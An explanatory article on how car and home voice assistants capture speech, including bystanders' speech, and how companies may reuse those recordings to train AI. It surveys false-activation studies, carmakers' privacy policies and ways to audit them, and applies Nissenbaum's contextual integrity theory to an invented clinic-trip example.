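# Using conversations recorded by voice assistants in cars and devices to train AI

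## Voice assistants in cars and homes, and what secondary use means

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant made voice assistants familiar on phones and home speakers during the 2010s. Many carmakers now build similar assistants into their cars, and drivers use them to find a route, change the music or send a message with both hands on the wheel.

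An assistant has to capture speech to do this. If the retention settings allow, the recording and its transcript can be kept long after the request, and whoever holds them can use them again. Lawyers and privacy researchers use the term "secondary use" to mean using data for a purpose other than the one for which a company collected it. The secondary use discussed here is training AI on speech that a device recorded to answer someone. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on whose speech it is and which AI the company trains with it.

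### The clinic trip

One recording can capture a lot, as this invented example shows. A man is driving a friend to her appointment at a cancer clinic, with his 12-year-old son in the back seat. The car's assistant runs under the man's account, and he accepted its terms when he set it up. He says the wake word, the phrase (such as "Hey Google") that makes the device start recording a request, and asks for the quickest route to the clinic, giving its name. His friend has been telling him that her biopsy found breast cancer and that her employer doesn't know yet, and she keeps talking while he speaks to the assistant. His son asks whether they'll still get him to Lincoln Middle School by noon.

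The microphone picks up all three, but only the driver addressed the assistant. His friend and his son are bystanders, meaning people whose speech the device captures although they neither hold the account nor addressed it. The driver's harmless-looking request also carries a risk, because someone who read only that request might conclude that he is the one with cancer.

### How an assistant answers one request

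Wake-word detection runs all the time. A small model on the device compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of the wake word and produces a score, and recording starts when the score passes a threshold set by engineers. A high threshold makes the device miss people who are talking to it, while a low one lets similar sounds, such as a voice on the radio, start a recording. A recording that starts when nobody meant to address the assistant is called a false activation, and no threshold prevents these entirely. In cars with Google's built-in software, drivers can also skip the wake word by tapping a microphone on the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*).

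The device then records until its software estimates that the speaker has finished, usually from a pause. On the clinic trip, that pause may come late because the friend is still talking.

Next, a speech recognition model turns the audio into text by estimating which words most probably produced that sound. Road noise, an unfamiliar accent or a second voice makes the estimate less accurate. Some cars use several microphones to mainly pick up sound from the driver's seat, but when that fails, the driver's transcript includes the friend's diagnosis.

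The transcript goes to a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works from the transcript, from earlier turns of the conversation and often from facts about the car, such as its position or battery charge. It produces either an answer or an instruction to another program, in this case the navigation system. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. (Some newer models take in sound and produce sound directly, which merges the middle steps.)

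Most of this chain after the wake word has usually run on a company's servers, which is why recordings leave the car. That is starting to change. Mercedes-Benz has announced a partnership with Liquid AI to run speech recognition, language understanding and reasoning on the car's own hardware in North America, with a first production release planned for the second half of 2026. The on-board models are meant to work alongside cloud models, though, so some speech may still leave the car. A home speaker follows the same steps.

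### From commands to conversation

Until recently, most car voice assistants recognised only preset phrases such as "navigate to", as InsideEVs noted in a review of the newer Mercedes system, and were not designed for conversation. According to R&D World, Mercedes-Benz has described its older assistant as good at about 20 predefined tasks and unreliable beyond them. Engineers call each such task an intent. The software matched a sentence to one intent, filled in details such as a name or address, and failed if no intent fitted. Recordings from such systems are mostly short, routine commands.

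Assistants built on language models don't limit users to a fixed menu of commands. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* tells customers that they no longer need predefined commands and can ask follow-up questions as they would of a person. GM (2026) goes further, describing the drive as sometimes "the only quiet moment you get in a busy day" and suggesting that customers use the time to think through ideas or prepare to talk with their boss about a promotion. Other sample requests include music that suits the children on board, although GM's fine print marks Gemini, the Google model behind the service, as 18+.

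So people have reason to say more, and to explain why they want something. The microphone also stays open longer. Agnihotri describes a mode called Gemini Live, still in beta, in which a driver says "Hey Google, let's talk" and can then interrupt the assistant mid-answer. To allow this, the software has to process sound while it is speaking, and presumably between turns as well. Ten minutes in this mode would pick up far more of the sound in the cabin than ten separate commands.

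GM announced on 28 April 2026 that Gemini would come to Cadillac, Chevrolet, Buick and GMC models from 2022 onward with Google's built-in software, and Google began its rollout to cars with that software within days. About 4 million GM cars in the United States are eligible for the update, but drivers have to opt in, and the number who have done so is bound to be smaller.

GM is building its own assistant to run alongside Gemini. In *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, Walford (2026) reported in August that GM expected to launch it before the end of the year. According to Dnistran, in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, GM announced on 21 October that the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq would be the first car to get it, with a software update to follow "in the coming months". The assistant had not launched by then, and does not seem to have done so by the start of December.

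Other carmakers are at various stages:

- Ford has put a chat assistant into its phone apps, for about 8 million customers, and plans to build it into some vehicles by 2027. Meanwhile it offers Gemini as an opt-in voice assistant in cars with its newer dashboard system, as reported in Carscoops' *Ford's New AI Reads Your Owner's Manual So You Never Have To*.
- BMW planned to introduce an assistant based on Amazon's Alexa+ in the second half of 2026, first in the iX3 in Germany and the US.
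- Mercedes-Benz combines AI from Google and Microsoft in the assistant of its CLA, according to Carsales. A separate update, which expands the use of ChatGPT in its voice assistant, covers 2 million vehicles, as noted in S&P Global's *Mercedes-Benz rolls out major MBUX 2.6 update globally*.
- Rivian began sending its assistant to all R1S and R1T vehicles on 12 May 2026, as reported by Levin, in *Rivian's New AI Voice Assistant Is Rolling Out*.
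- Tesla added "Hey Grok", which uses the Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in spring 2026. It could handle navigation but not climate or media when Electrek compared it with Rivian's.

### Who handles the recording

Several companies may handle what the driver on the clinic trip says, though he probably thinks he is talking to his car. The carmaker usually sets the terms of the car's connected services. A speech supplier provides the recognition software, and a model supplier provides the language model. A review contractor may employ people for human review, which means listening to recordings or reading transcripts to label them or check the system.

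One firm can fill more than one of these roles, and drivers can't always tell which firm does what. Walford reported that GM has not disclosed whose language model its own assistant uses. Rivian has said that its assistant will choose the best of several models for each task, according to Engadget's *Rivian is rolling out its AI-powered voice assistant*, so the supplier may differ from one request to the next. When GM's assistant has no clear answer, a human OnStar Advisor will take over. The advisor listens in order to help the driver at that moment, while a reviewer listens later to improve the system.

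A carmaker's privacy promise may not cover its AI supplier. Tesla tells owners that conversations with Grok "remain anonymous to Tesla" and are not linked to them or their vehicle, and that xAI processes the conversations under xAI's own privacy notice. The promise of anonymity describes what Tesla can see. It leaves open what xAI keeps and what xAI may do with it, the concern Fortune (2025) raised when Grok first arrived in the cars. Drivers can also sign in and sync their history across devices, which implies that some record is tied to an account. The contracts between carmaker and suppliers may well determine who can reuse the speech, but drivers seldom see them.

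### Four uses of one recording

The driver expects the assistant to use what they say to answer their request. For the clinic trip, the assistant needs the clinic's name and the car's position, and it needs no more data once the car has arrived. A memory feature extends this use a little. Engadget reported that Rivian's assistant saves what it learns about a driver to that driver's profile so that it doesn't confuse members of one household. If the profile is used only for the same person's later requests, this still looks like answering requests.

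Suppose, though, that the navigation system picks the wrong branch of the clinic. An engineer needs the recording, or at least the transcript, to find out whether the recogniser got the name wrong or the language model selected the wrong branch. Fixing faults this way takes few recordings, and the engineer no longer needs them after finding the cause.

To improve the assistant, the company collects recordings from many drivers, has people or software correct the transcripts, and adjusts the models until they make fewer errors. A driver whose recording is used also benefits, because his car gets the next update, but the company does not need his recording in particular.

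The last use is training a general model that the supplier also offers in products unrelated to the car, such as a chatbot or an office transcription service. The friend's account of her biopsy would then help shape a product that she and the driver may never use.

All but the first of these are secondary uses under the definition above, though few people would put repairs and a new chatbot in the same category. Companies often don't distinguish between them. BMW Group writes that its assistant uses dialogues to respond more precisely to future commands, which could mean that it remembers what one driver said or that it is trained on everybody's speech. Rivian's *Core Vehicle Data Notice*, which covers records of the vehicle's performance and not conversations, lists repair and safety in the same sentence as "future product development". According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the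 car processes camera data on board by default to run features such as Autopark, and Tesla needs the owner's separate consent before it receives camera recordings for what it calls fleet learning. This separates running a feature from training on its data, and a carmaker could make the same distinction for speech.

### Why companies want the recordings

A speech recogniser learns from examples of audio paired with the correct words, and it does best on speech that resembles its examples. Clean recordings of people reading a script are a poor match for speech in a car at motorway speed with the fan on. If few speakers with a given accent appear in the training data, the recogniser will make more errors for everyone with that accent, and those drivers will have to repeat themselves or use the screen instead. TeckNexus' *GM to Add Google Gemini AI to OnStar in 2026* lists better handling of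 accents and phrasing among the gains expected for drivers from the move to Gemini.

Real requests also contain things that engineers would not think to write down. People change their minds mid-sentence, use a family nickname for a place, or ask for two things at once. A language model trained on such requests and on what the driver did next can learn which interpretation was right. This could mean fewer errors and less time looking at a screen, and people whose speech the current system handles badly might get an assistant that works at all.

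Instead of using customers' recordings, a company can pay volunteers to drive around and talk, mix recorded road noise into clean speech, or generate artificial voices. These substitutes probably meet part of the need. How much customers' recordings add is an empirical question, and GM, BMW and Mercedes-Benz give no figures for it in their announcements.

Companies also have a commercial reason. In Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly*, the analyst Stephanie Brinley argues that people will use an assistant more if it is easy and natural to talk to, and that carmakers are trying to create services customers will buy. GM's software and subscription revenue was on pace for $10.5 billion in 2026, according to the same article. Walford reported that GM also regards the vehicle data behind its own assistant as its property and as an advantage over outside suppliers. GM's earlier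 reuse of driving data has brought it into conflict with US regulators.

The clinic recording is useful to a company that wants to improve its speech recogniser. It has three voices of different ages, two of them talking over a request, and the noise of a moving car in the background. Systems fail on audio like this, so engineers have the most to learn from it. Filtering out the friend and the boy would protect them, but it would also remove much of what makes the recording useful.

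## Tracing a recording from the microphone to the training set

The simplest way to check what a company does with customers' speech is to trace one recording. An auditor needs to find out what triggered it, what left the device, who received audio and who received only text, how long each recipient keeps it, whether anyone picks it for review, whether it enters a training set, and what the delete button erases. Outsiders can test the first two with a camera and a laptop, though it takes time. Evidence for the rest comes mostly from privacy notices, supplier contracts and the company's own records of what went into a model. Customers can read the notices but seldom the contracts or records.

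### What starts a recording

Google tells drivers of cars with its built-in software to wait for a tone after the wake word or a button press before speaking. But it warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Gemini in these cars and on phones, that recordings may begin a few seconds before activation. On the clinic trip, those seconds could contain the friend's remark that her employer doesn't know.

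False activations take more work to measure. Two teams did it carefully in 2020, both with home speakers.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, a little over a million words. They did this twice in the US and twice in the UK. A camera filmed the speakers' lights, a server recorded the network traffic, and the researchers checked the activation logs that Amazon and Google provide to account holders. If a speaker lit up and the subtitles around that moment didn't contain the wake word, they counted a false activation.

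The headline figure from Dubois and colleagues, 0.95 false activations an hour, comes from the worst pairing of device and show, a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all 12 shows, the worst device in the US tests had 54 distinct false activations, or about 0.4 per hour of dialogue. Press coverage such as TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* gave a figure of up to 19 a day, but the researchers have since replaced their preliminary findings after improving their analysis, so the final paper's rates are safer to cite.

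The median false activation lasted 4 seconds or less, depending on the device, but about one in ten of those on Apple's HomePod lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to capture a sentence about someone's health. Most did not recur reliably when the team replayed the same audio, so an auditor who plays a clip once and sees no light has only weak evidence that the clip won't activate the device. Foreign-language and mumbled dialogue seemed to cause more false activations, so people who don't speak English clearly may face a higher risk of accidental recording.

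In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor on each speaker's indicator. They played 24-hour samples of TV shows, newscasts and speech datasets, replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and had two people confirm that nobody had said the wake word. Over 13 English samples (312 hours), Microsoft's "Cortana" had 197 false triggers, "Alexa" 99, "OK/Hey Google" 16 and "Hey Siri" 8. That is about one every 3 hours of audio for "Alexa" and one every 39 hours for "Hey Siri". The phrase "a lesson" could set off an Alexa speaker, and "a city" could set off Siri.

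The same team reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The software gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 and started sending audio when the score exceeded 0.57. While the speaker was playing music or in a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably so that people could interrupt. If a car's assistant worked the same way, it would use the lower threshold for a large part of many drives.

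A larger model on Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again, and the other major vendors used a similar second check. For many wake words, about half of the false triggers passed it, although only 8 of Cortana's 197 did. When the second check fails, the upload stops after a second or two. When it passes, 10 seconds or more of speech can leave the room. A company that says it catches false activations may therefore mean that it catches them after some audio has already reached its servers. (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, later put their published dataset at more than 350 verified triggers, where the preprint had more than 1,000.)

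These rates are six years old and the software has changed, but the problem remains. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav of Samsung tested a new filter on 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant. Human annotators had marked 1,309 of them (36%) as unintentional. That percentage doesn't show how common unintentional interactions are in ordinary use, because the test set wasn't a sample of ordinary use. Of the 2,358 intentional requests, 525 had one other person talking in the background, much as on the clinic trip.

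Samsung's filter runs after speech recognition and decides whether the assistant should act on what it has transcribed, so a transcript already exists even when the filter prevents an unwanted answer. At the middle of three settings, it blocked 41% of unintentional activations, compared with 25% for the same model without a memory of past mistakes. It also wrongly blocked 6.5% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions.

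What happens to that transcript depends on the company. If Gemini responds to a false activation, Google treats the input like any other and, depending on the user's settings, can use it to improve Gemini and other generative models. Google also uses such transcripts to reduce unintended activations. Thorsten Holz, one of the Bochum team that tested the 11 speakers, told Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) that systems "can only be improved using such data", though he found it alarming that private conversations can end up with strangers.

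Both 2020 methods would also work in a parked car. A tester could play several hours of recorded talk radio with a known transcript, film the dashboard, and compare the footage with the account's activity history, then repeat the test with music on. A driver can do a rougher version by looking through that history for entries nobody meant to make.

### What a small rate means across a fleet

Neither 2020 study tested a car, so this illustration uses assumed rates. If 4 million cars, about the number of GM vehicles eligible for Gemini in the US, each had one false activation a week, they would produce 4 million unintended clips a week. If a company sampled 1% of those for review, its reviewers would get 40,000 clips a week.

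One a week is a plausible guess. In a car with seven hours of talk or radio speech a week, that is 0.14 an hour, which lies between the rates Schönherr and colleagues measured for "OK/Hey Google" (0.05) and "Alexa" (0.32). At the lower rate, the total would be about 1.4 million clips. It would fall further because many owners won't have opted in.

At five seconds each, 40,000 clips come to about 56 hours of audio, which two or three reviewers could get through in a week. If the company randomly samples just 1% of clips, the chance that a given driver has at least one unintended clip in the sample within a year is still 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

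### Assistants that keep listening

Counting false activations makes less sense in a mode such as Gemini Live, which keeps the microphone open by design. Gemini also cannot tell the driver from a passenger, according to GMC's *Google Gemini*. Suppose the driver on the clinic trip had started a Live session to plan a holiday. His friend could talk about her diagnosis for twenty minutes and the false-activation count would still be zero, because he meant to start the session. Google asks users such as him to get permission before they record people in a Live chat.

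A CNN reporter let Siri Recap on an Apple Watch listen to conversations for weeks, according to *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks*, posted in November 2026 by EPIC, a US privacy group. Calli Schroeder of EPIC doubted that an assistant can have more information about its user and still preserve privacy.

An auditor of such products should ask how many minutes of audio a typical session captures, what ends the session, and whether the software drops other people's speech before storing anything. To test the last point, two people can hold a scripted conversation near the device, with only one of them addressing it, and then check the saved transcript for the other's lines.

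### What leaves the device

Network traffic can show whether audio leaves a device even when encryption hides the content. Dubois and colleagues recorded a week of traffic from each idle speaker, then asked it a short question at least 135 times. They compared two numbers: B, the highest rate of data going to the assistant's servers while the speaker was idle, and A, the lowest peak rate during a question. The threshold was halfway between them:

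X = (A + B) / 2

For the Echo Dot, background traffic was 8.9 kilobytes per second and traffic from a question was 15.5, so the researchers counted anything above 12.2 as a transmission. For the HomePod, background traffic was 146 kilobytes per second and traffic from a question was only 7. Because the background traffic could hide a question, no threshold would separate the two, and the test was useless for that device.

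Between 96% and 99% of the false activations that the team caught on camera, depending on the device, also appeared in Amazon's and Google's logs. Four didn't, and for three of those the network traffic suggested that the device had been sending audio. The history that a company shows its customers is therefore good evidence, but it could be missing entries.

Cars are harder to test because they usually send data over their own mobile connection, which bypasses the auditor's equipment. If the car can join a Wi-Fi hotspot, the traffic test may still work. A cruder check is to park where there is no signal and see which requests succeed. GMC, for example, promises limited offline functions for Gemini. A request that works offline doesn't need the cloud, but the car could still upload a record of it later.

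Where a device processes speech can also change after purchase. Three Echo models used to have an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let the speaker process commands itself. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025, and few people had used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. In an email quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025), Amazon said that its generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon moved these customers to a setting called "don't save recordings", which sends the audio to Amazon and deletes it after the request is processed.

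The two settings may have the same effect for most purposes, but a customer with a laptop could check the old promise, while checking the new one requires access to Amazon's servers. The new promise also covers recordings, so an auditor should ask separately whether Amazon deletes the transcripts too.

### Who receives audio and who receives text

A recording carries a person's voice, apparent age and mood as well as their words. A transcript leaves out most of what the voice reveals but keeps what was said, including the friend's diagnosis. Companies have different rules for handling audio and transcripts. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, allows only Apple employees to review audio, but lets the company use outside service providers to process and store the data. Google sends material to outside reviewers after disconnecting it from the user's account.

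One recipient of voice data from Hyundai and Kia cars is publicly known, but most other details are not. In October 2024, the Australian consumer group CHOICE examined the privacy policies of the country's ten most popular car brands and sent questions to their makers. CHOICE's *Drive one of these car brands?* reports that Kia collects data from the use of voice recognition and shares it "on an aggregate and on identifying basis" with Cerence, a US company that supplies voice and AI products to carmakers. Hyundai, which has the same parent company, also shares voice recognition data with Cerence.

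CHOICE (2024) wrote in both its article and its press release that Kia and Hyundai "collect and share" the data, and it mentioned no payment from Cerence. Its findings therefore don't support some press reports that the carmakers had sold the data. Kia calls Cerence its provider, which suggests that Kia pays Cerence for its services.

Kia's wording does support something quite serious, which is that some of what Cerence receives can identify a person. It leaves open what "voice recognition data" consists of. It could be audio, transcripts, or voiceprints (numerical patterns that can identify a speaker), and CHOICE treats all voice recognition data as biometric without settling which it is. It also leaves open whether Cerence may train its own products on the data. That Cerence sells AI makes this plausible and worth asking about, but it isn't evidence that it happens. The document to ask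 for is the contract between the carmaker and Cerence, in particular the clauses on what Cerence may do with the data once it has answered the request. (A lawsuit over voiceprints has also named Cerence.)

Vanessa Teague of the Australian National University told CHOICE that the idea of de-identifying a voice was nonsense. That seems mostly right for audio, since the voice itself can identify the speaker. An engineer can remove names from a transcript, although a story as particular as the friend's might still identify her. Ibrahim Khalil of RMIT University, who also spoke to CHOICE, objected to sending raw data at all, because software in the car could learn from driving data there and send out only the resulting model.

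The carmakers' replies were also useful. CHOICE had reported that Tesla collects voice data. After publication, Tesla gave a more exact answer than its policy had, saying that its cars keep only the transcription of voice commands, not the audio. That reply dates from October 2024, before Grok was added to the cars, so it doesn't establish what xAI receives. When asked what it meant by sharing data "to provide functionality", MG at first declined to comment and later ruled out sharing it with insurers and advertising agencies. Mazda never explained what its "voice consumption" data was.

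### Defaults and retention

GM's terms for its own assistant are in General Motors' *U.S. Consumer Privacy Statement* (2026), last updated on 17 June. Compared with the others, they look like this:

| Assistant | Default | Retention | Training use | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | Apple uses recordings for improvement only if the user opts in | Up to 2 years, longer for the reviewed subset | Audio and transcripts may improve Siri and other language features; Apple names fine-tuning | Leave the setting off, or turn it off later |
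| Gemini, including in cars (Google) | Transcripts included while "Keep activity" is on; audio excluded | 18 months; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Transcripts, and audio if the user opts in | Turn off "Keep activity" or use temporary chats |
| Alexa on Echo (The Washington Times) | Audio goes to Amazon's cloud | Amazon deletes audio after the request under "don't save recordings" | Not settled by the 2025 change | "Don't save recordings"; the on-device option has ended |
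| GM's own assistants (General Motors) | GM may collect transcripts, destinations, contacts and call history | No fixed period | "Internal research or product development" | No separate switch; request deletion or leave OnStar |
| Tesla with Grok | Tesla keeps transcripts of its own voice commands, no audio; xAI handles Grok conversations | For Grok, xAI's terms | For Grok, xAI's terms | For Grok, xAI's terms |

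Of these, Apple's terms are the clearest opt-in, but they involve more than one setting. The choice someone makes when setting up an iPhone also applies to Siri devices they later set up with it. Accessibility features such as Voice Control have a separate opt-in, and Apple's *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy* (2025) allows the company to use data from those features to improve Siri. Someone who refuses the Siri setting but accepts the accessibility one could therefore still contribute to Siri.

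Google's default is more typical of the companies that make language models. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of 28 policy documents from six US developers, among them Google and Amazon. All six used customers' chats for training by default. The study concerned chatbots, but Gemini in a car comes under the same notice as Gemini on a phone. (For Amazon it covered the Nova chatbot, so it doesn't fill the gap in the Alexa row.)

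GM keeps precise location data from its cars for up to 3 years, seatbelt records for up to 6 years and records of hard braking for up to 6 months. For conversations with its assistants, it says only that it will keep personal information as long as its stated purposes require. Those purposes include product development, which has no natural end, so this could be a long time. GM asks for consent before it routinely collects images from exterior cameras, and lets owners pause that collection. It lists no equivalent control for assistant transcripts.

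An opt-in only counts if the customer gave it. GM tells dealers in GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in* not to accept the Gemini screen on a customer's behalf. One way to check is to compare the time of consent with the date the customer collected the car. If consent came first, someone at the dealership probably tapped the button.

### What reviewers sample

Apple says it reviews a "small subset" of interactions, and Google refers to "a subset" of chats. Neither company gives a percentage in these terms. An auditor should ask for the number of clips per month and, more importantly, the rule for choosing them.

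A random sample would consist mostly of ordinary requests for directions and music. A company that wants to find faults has good reason to select requests that people repeated or cancelled, and clips with low recognition scores. This would bring in far more false activations and overlapping conversations than random sampling. The clinic recording would have a poor chance of being selected at random but a very good chance of being selected this way. The sampling instructions for the review queue, along with a month of counts from it, would show which method a company uses.

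Human review may continue after a user turns off training. With "Keep activity" off, Google still uses human reviewers to help protect itself, its users and the public. Reviewers may also see more than the recording. Apple's reviewers can look at related data, such as the names in a user's contacts, if a Siri request calls for it.

### What enters training, and the words companies use for it

Companies rarely state plainly in their privacy notices that they train AI on what users say. They usually write some version of "improve our services", which can cover anything from fixing a crash to building a new model. Google also uses this phrase, but adds that this extends to generative AI models. Apple says that it may, for example, use transcripts to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition models, which means training existing models further. General Motors lists "internal research or product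 development" among its uses for assistant conversations but doesn't mention training.

One way to test the vague phrase is to replace it with "train a language model" and check whether doing so would break the company's notice. It wouldn't break GM's statement. GM's planned assistant will be "fine-tuned with proprietary vehicle data", according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. Vehicle data need not include conversations, so this doesn't show that GM trains on them. But training is a normal part of developing this product, so it is reasonable to assume that GM has kept that option open.

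Google does not use audio from Gemini to improve its services by default, but a different setting covers transcripts. With "Keep activity" on and the audio setting off, Google can train on a transcript of the friend's words but not on the audio of her voice.

Then there are the exceptions:

- With "Keep activity" off, Google doesn't train on a user's future chats unless they send feedback. Feedback can bring the last 24 hours of chats with it. A driver who reports that Gemini chose the wrong branch of the clinic may therefore hand over everything else he said that day.
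- Google's Gemini settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.
- General Motors doesn't count de-identified data as personal information, and allows itself to use such data for purposes outside its privacy statement. How well it removes the identifying details from a conversation then becomes the whole question.

To find out what a company put into a model, an auditor needs training records that show which datasets went into each version, what dates they cover, and which settings the company used to select them. If the company cooperates, the auditor can also run a direct test by saying an invented phrase from a test account, waiting a few weeks, and asking the engineers to find every copy. If they can't, the company probably can't keep a promise to exclude someone's speech from training either.

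### One request under two policies

The driver's request to Gemini in a GM car can fall under two companies' policies. Google's notice covers Gemini. GM's statement excludes third-party services but applies to the location data GM collects through OnStar, its connected-car service. So Google may hold the sentence in which he named the clinic, while GM holds a record that his car went there.

Google stores only a general area with Gemini activity, which is larger than 3 square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. That protects him less than it might, because the transcript includes the clinic's name. Google can also have a record of the trip itself from Maps in the car. For this trip and sensor data, it uses an identifier that resets regularly and isn't associated with the account, whereas data from its assistant may be associated with the account.

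GM's wording leaves it unclear whether the company collects conversations with Gemini. GM says it may collect information when customers use AI assistants "in your vehicle", which could be read to include Gemini, but the clause on third-party services suggests otherwise. A customer could use only Gemini for a week, then ask GM for a copy of their data and see whether it includes any conversations.

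Once GM's own assistant arrives, the same request made in the same car will fall under GM's terms, which have no fixed retention period and no separate switch. The driver may not notice the change. Auditors therefore need to record which assistant answered each request before looking up any policy.

### What deletion reaches

If the driver deletes the clinic request from his Gemini activity, the copy linked to his account should be deleted. Any copy that a human reviewer has already seen stays for up to three years, because Google has disconnected it from his account. Data in other Google services also stays, as does the location record held by General Motors, which he has to ask GM to delete. GM offers deletion to all consumers covered by its statement, but it must first verify their identity.

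Apple's design has a similar side effect. The identifier attached to Siri recordings changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple account. This makes it harder for anyone at Apple to assemble one person's requests, and presumably also harder to find them when that person wants them deleted. Apple explains how to delete the transcripts on the device. For recordings that users have already shared to help improve Siri, it gives the two-year limit and the exception for reviewed material.

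A user can test whether a company deletes recordings by requesting a copy of their data, deleting the activity, waiting for the company's stated deletion period to end, and requesting another copy. This works only for data that the company can still connect to the account. A reviewed clip stored without an account attached would be missing from both copies, so an auditor has to check the review store itself. Deleting a recording from every store doesn't change a model that was already trained on it.

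## Judging whether the use fits the setting: contextual integrity

An auditor who has traced the clinic recording knows where it went, but still has to decide whether it should have gone there. A clause in a privacy notice can't answer that question, since companies write their own notices. Many privacy researchers would turn to contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under this theory, a company respects privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it perhaps the dominant academic theory of privacy, but thinks courts would be unwise to adopt it.

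*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) begins with surveillance in public places. Many people object to cameras on the street even though what they do there isn't secret, which suggests that privacy protects more than secrets. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divided social life into spheres, each with its own rules of justice. She argued that the rules for information also vary by sphere, and that public surveillance breaks them.

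The theory does not treat sharing information as wrong in itself. On the clinic trip, the driver gives up no privacy by telling an assistant his destination, because a navigation system needs that information. Nissenbaum explained in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that people who talk of trading privacy for convenience have already assumed that privacy means stopping the flow of information.

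### The five parameters

To describe a flow of information, an analyst fills in five values:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information, such as a symptom or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes on, such as "with consent" or "in confidence"

When a patient tells her doctor about a lump, she is both the subject and the sender of the information, the doctor is the recipient, and the information is shared in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing change. Most people would call that a betrayal, even though it creates no new information about her.

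The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. It can be consent, but it can also be a legal requirement, a purchase, or reciprocity, where both sides learn about each other. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to answer the argument that a street camera captures only what any passer-by could see. People can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

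She also warns against treating a setting as a place. A setting consists of roles, activities and purposes, so a hospital building alone isn't one. This matters in a car because several settings can share the cabin. On the clinic trip, a customer is using a navigation service, two friends are talking about an illness, and a father is looking after his son, while the microphone picks up all of it as one stream of sound.

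### Judging a new practice

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, sets out nine steps for judging a new practice, which Internet2 reproduces in a page of extracts and Zimmer (2018) restates for researchers who work with large datasets. In slightly plainer words:

1. Describe the practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the setting at a familiar level, such as health care, and any narrower setting within it, such as a teaching hospital.
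3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the norms that people already follow there, and note where the practice departs from them.
6. Make a first assessment.
7. Consider the harms, and the effects on freedom, fairness and power.
8. Consider how the practice affects the purposes and values of the setting itself.
9. Recommend for or against it.

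A departure at step 5 counts as a prima facie violation, meaning the practice is presumed wrong until someone shows that it is morally better than what it replaces. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* adds a third possible result besides conforming to a norm and breaching one: a lacuna, where no existing norm covers the flow. An analyst who finds a breach or a lacuna then evaluates the practice.

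Step 8 distinguishes the theory from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Doctors in many places must report certain infectious diseases to health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this exception because it serves the purposes of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. The same reasoning rules out telling employers. She points out that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care.

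For recorded speech, then, the test is whether training AI on it better serves the setting where the person was speaking than answering the request and deleting the recording would.

### The clinic trip, speaker by speaker

Suppose an outside speech supplier handles the driver's request. Under the old practice, the supplier answers the request and deletes the recording. Under the new practice, it keeps the audio and transcript by default and uses them to train the car assistant's speech recogniser. Bold type marks the values that change.

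| Speech | Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's request | Original | Driver, indirectly his friend | Driver | Speech supplier | Name of the cancer clinic | Only to answer the request |
| | Training | Driver, indirectly his friend | Driver | Speech supplier | Name of the cancer clinic | **Kept and reused by default** |
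| Friend's remarks | Original | Friend | Friend | Driver | Diagnosis; her employer doesn't know | In confidence |
| | Training | Friend | **The car** | **Speech supplier** | Diagnosis; her employer doesn't know | **Without her agreement** |
| Son's question | Original | Son | Son | His father | School, and when he must be there | Within the family |
| | Training | Son | **The car** | **Speech supplier** | School, and when he must be there | **Without a parent's decision** |

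For the driver's request, only one value changes, and even that depends on how the analyst fills in the last column. A company could write "under the terms of service" in both rows and report no change. This is a weakness in the five parameters when a company reuses data it already holds, because the information doesn't move to anyone new. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how the information is used. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can get around limits on receiving data by buying the firm that holds it. Anyone applying the theory to AI training should probably add a column for use.

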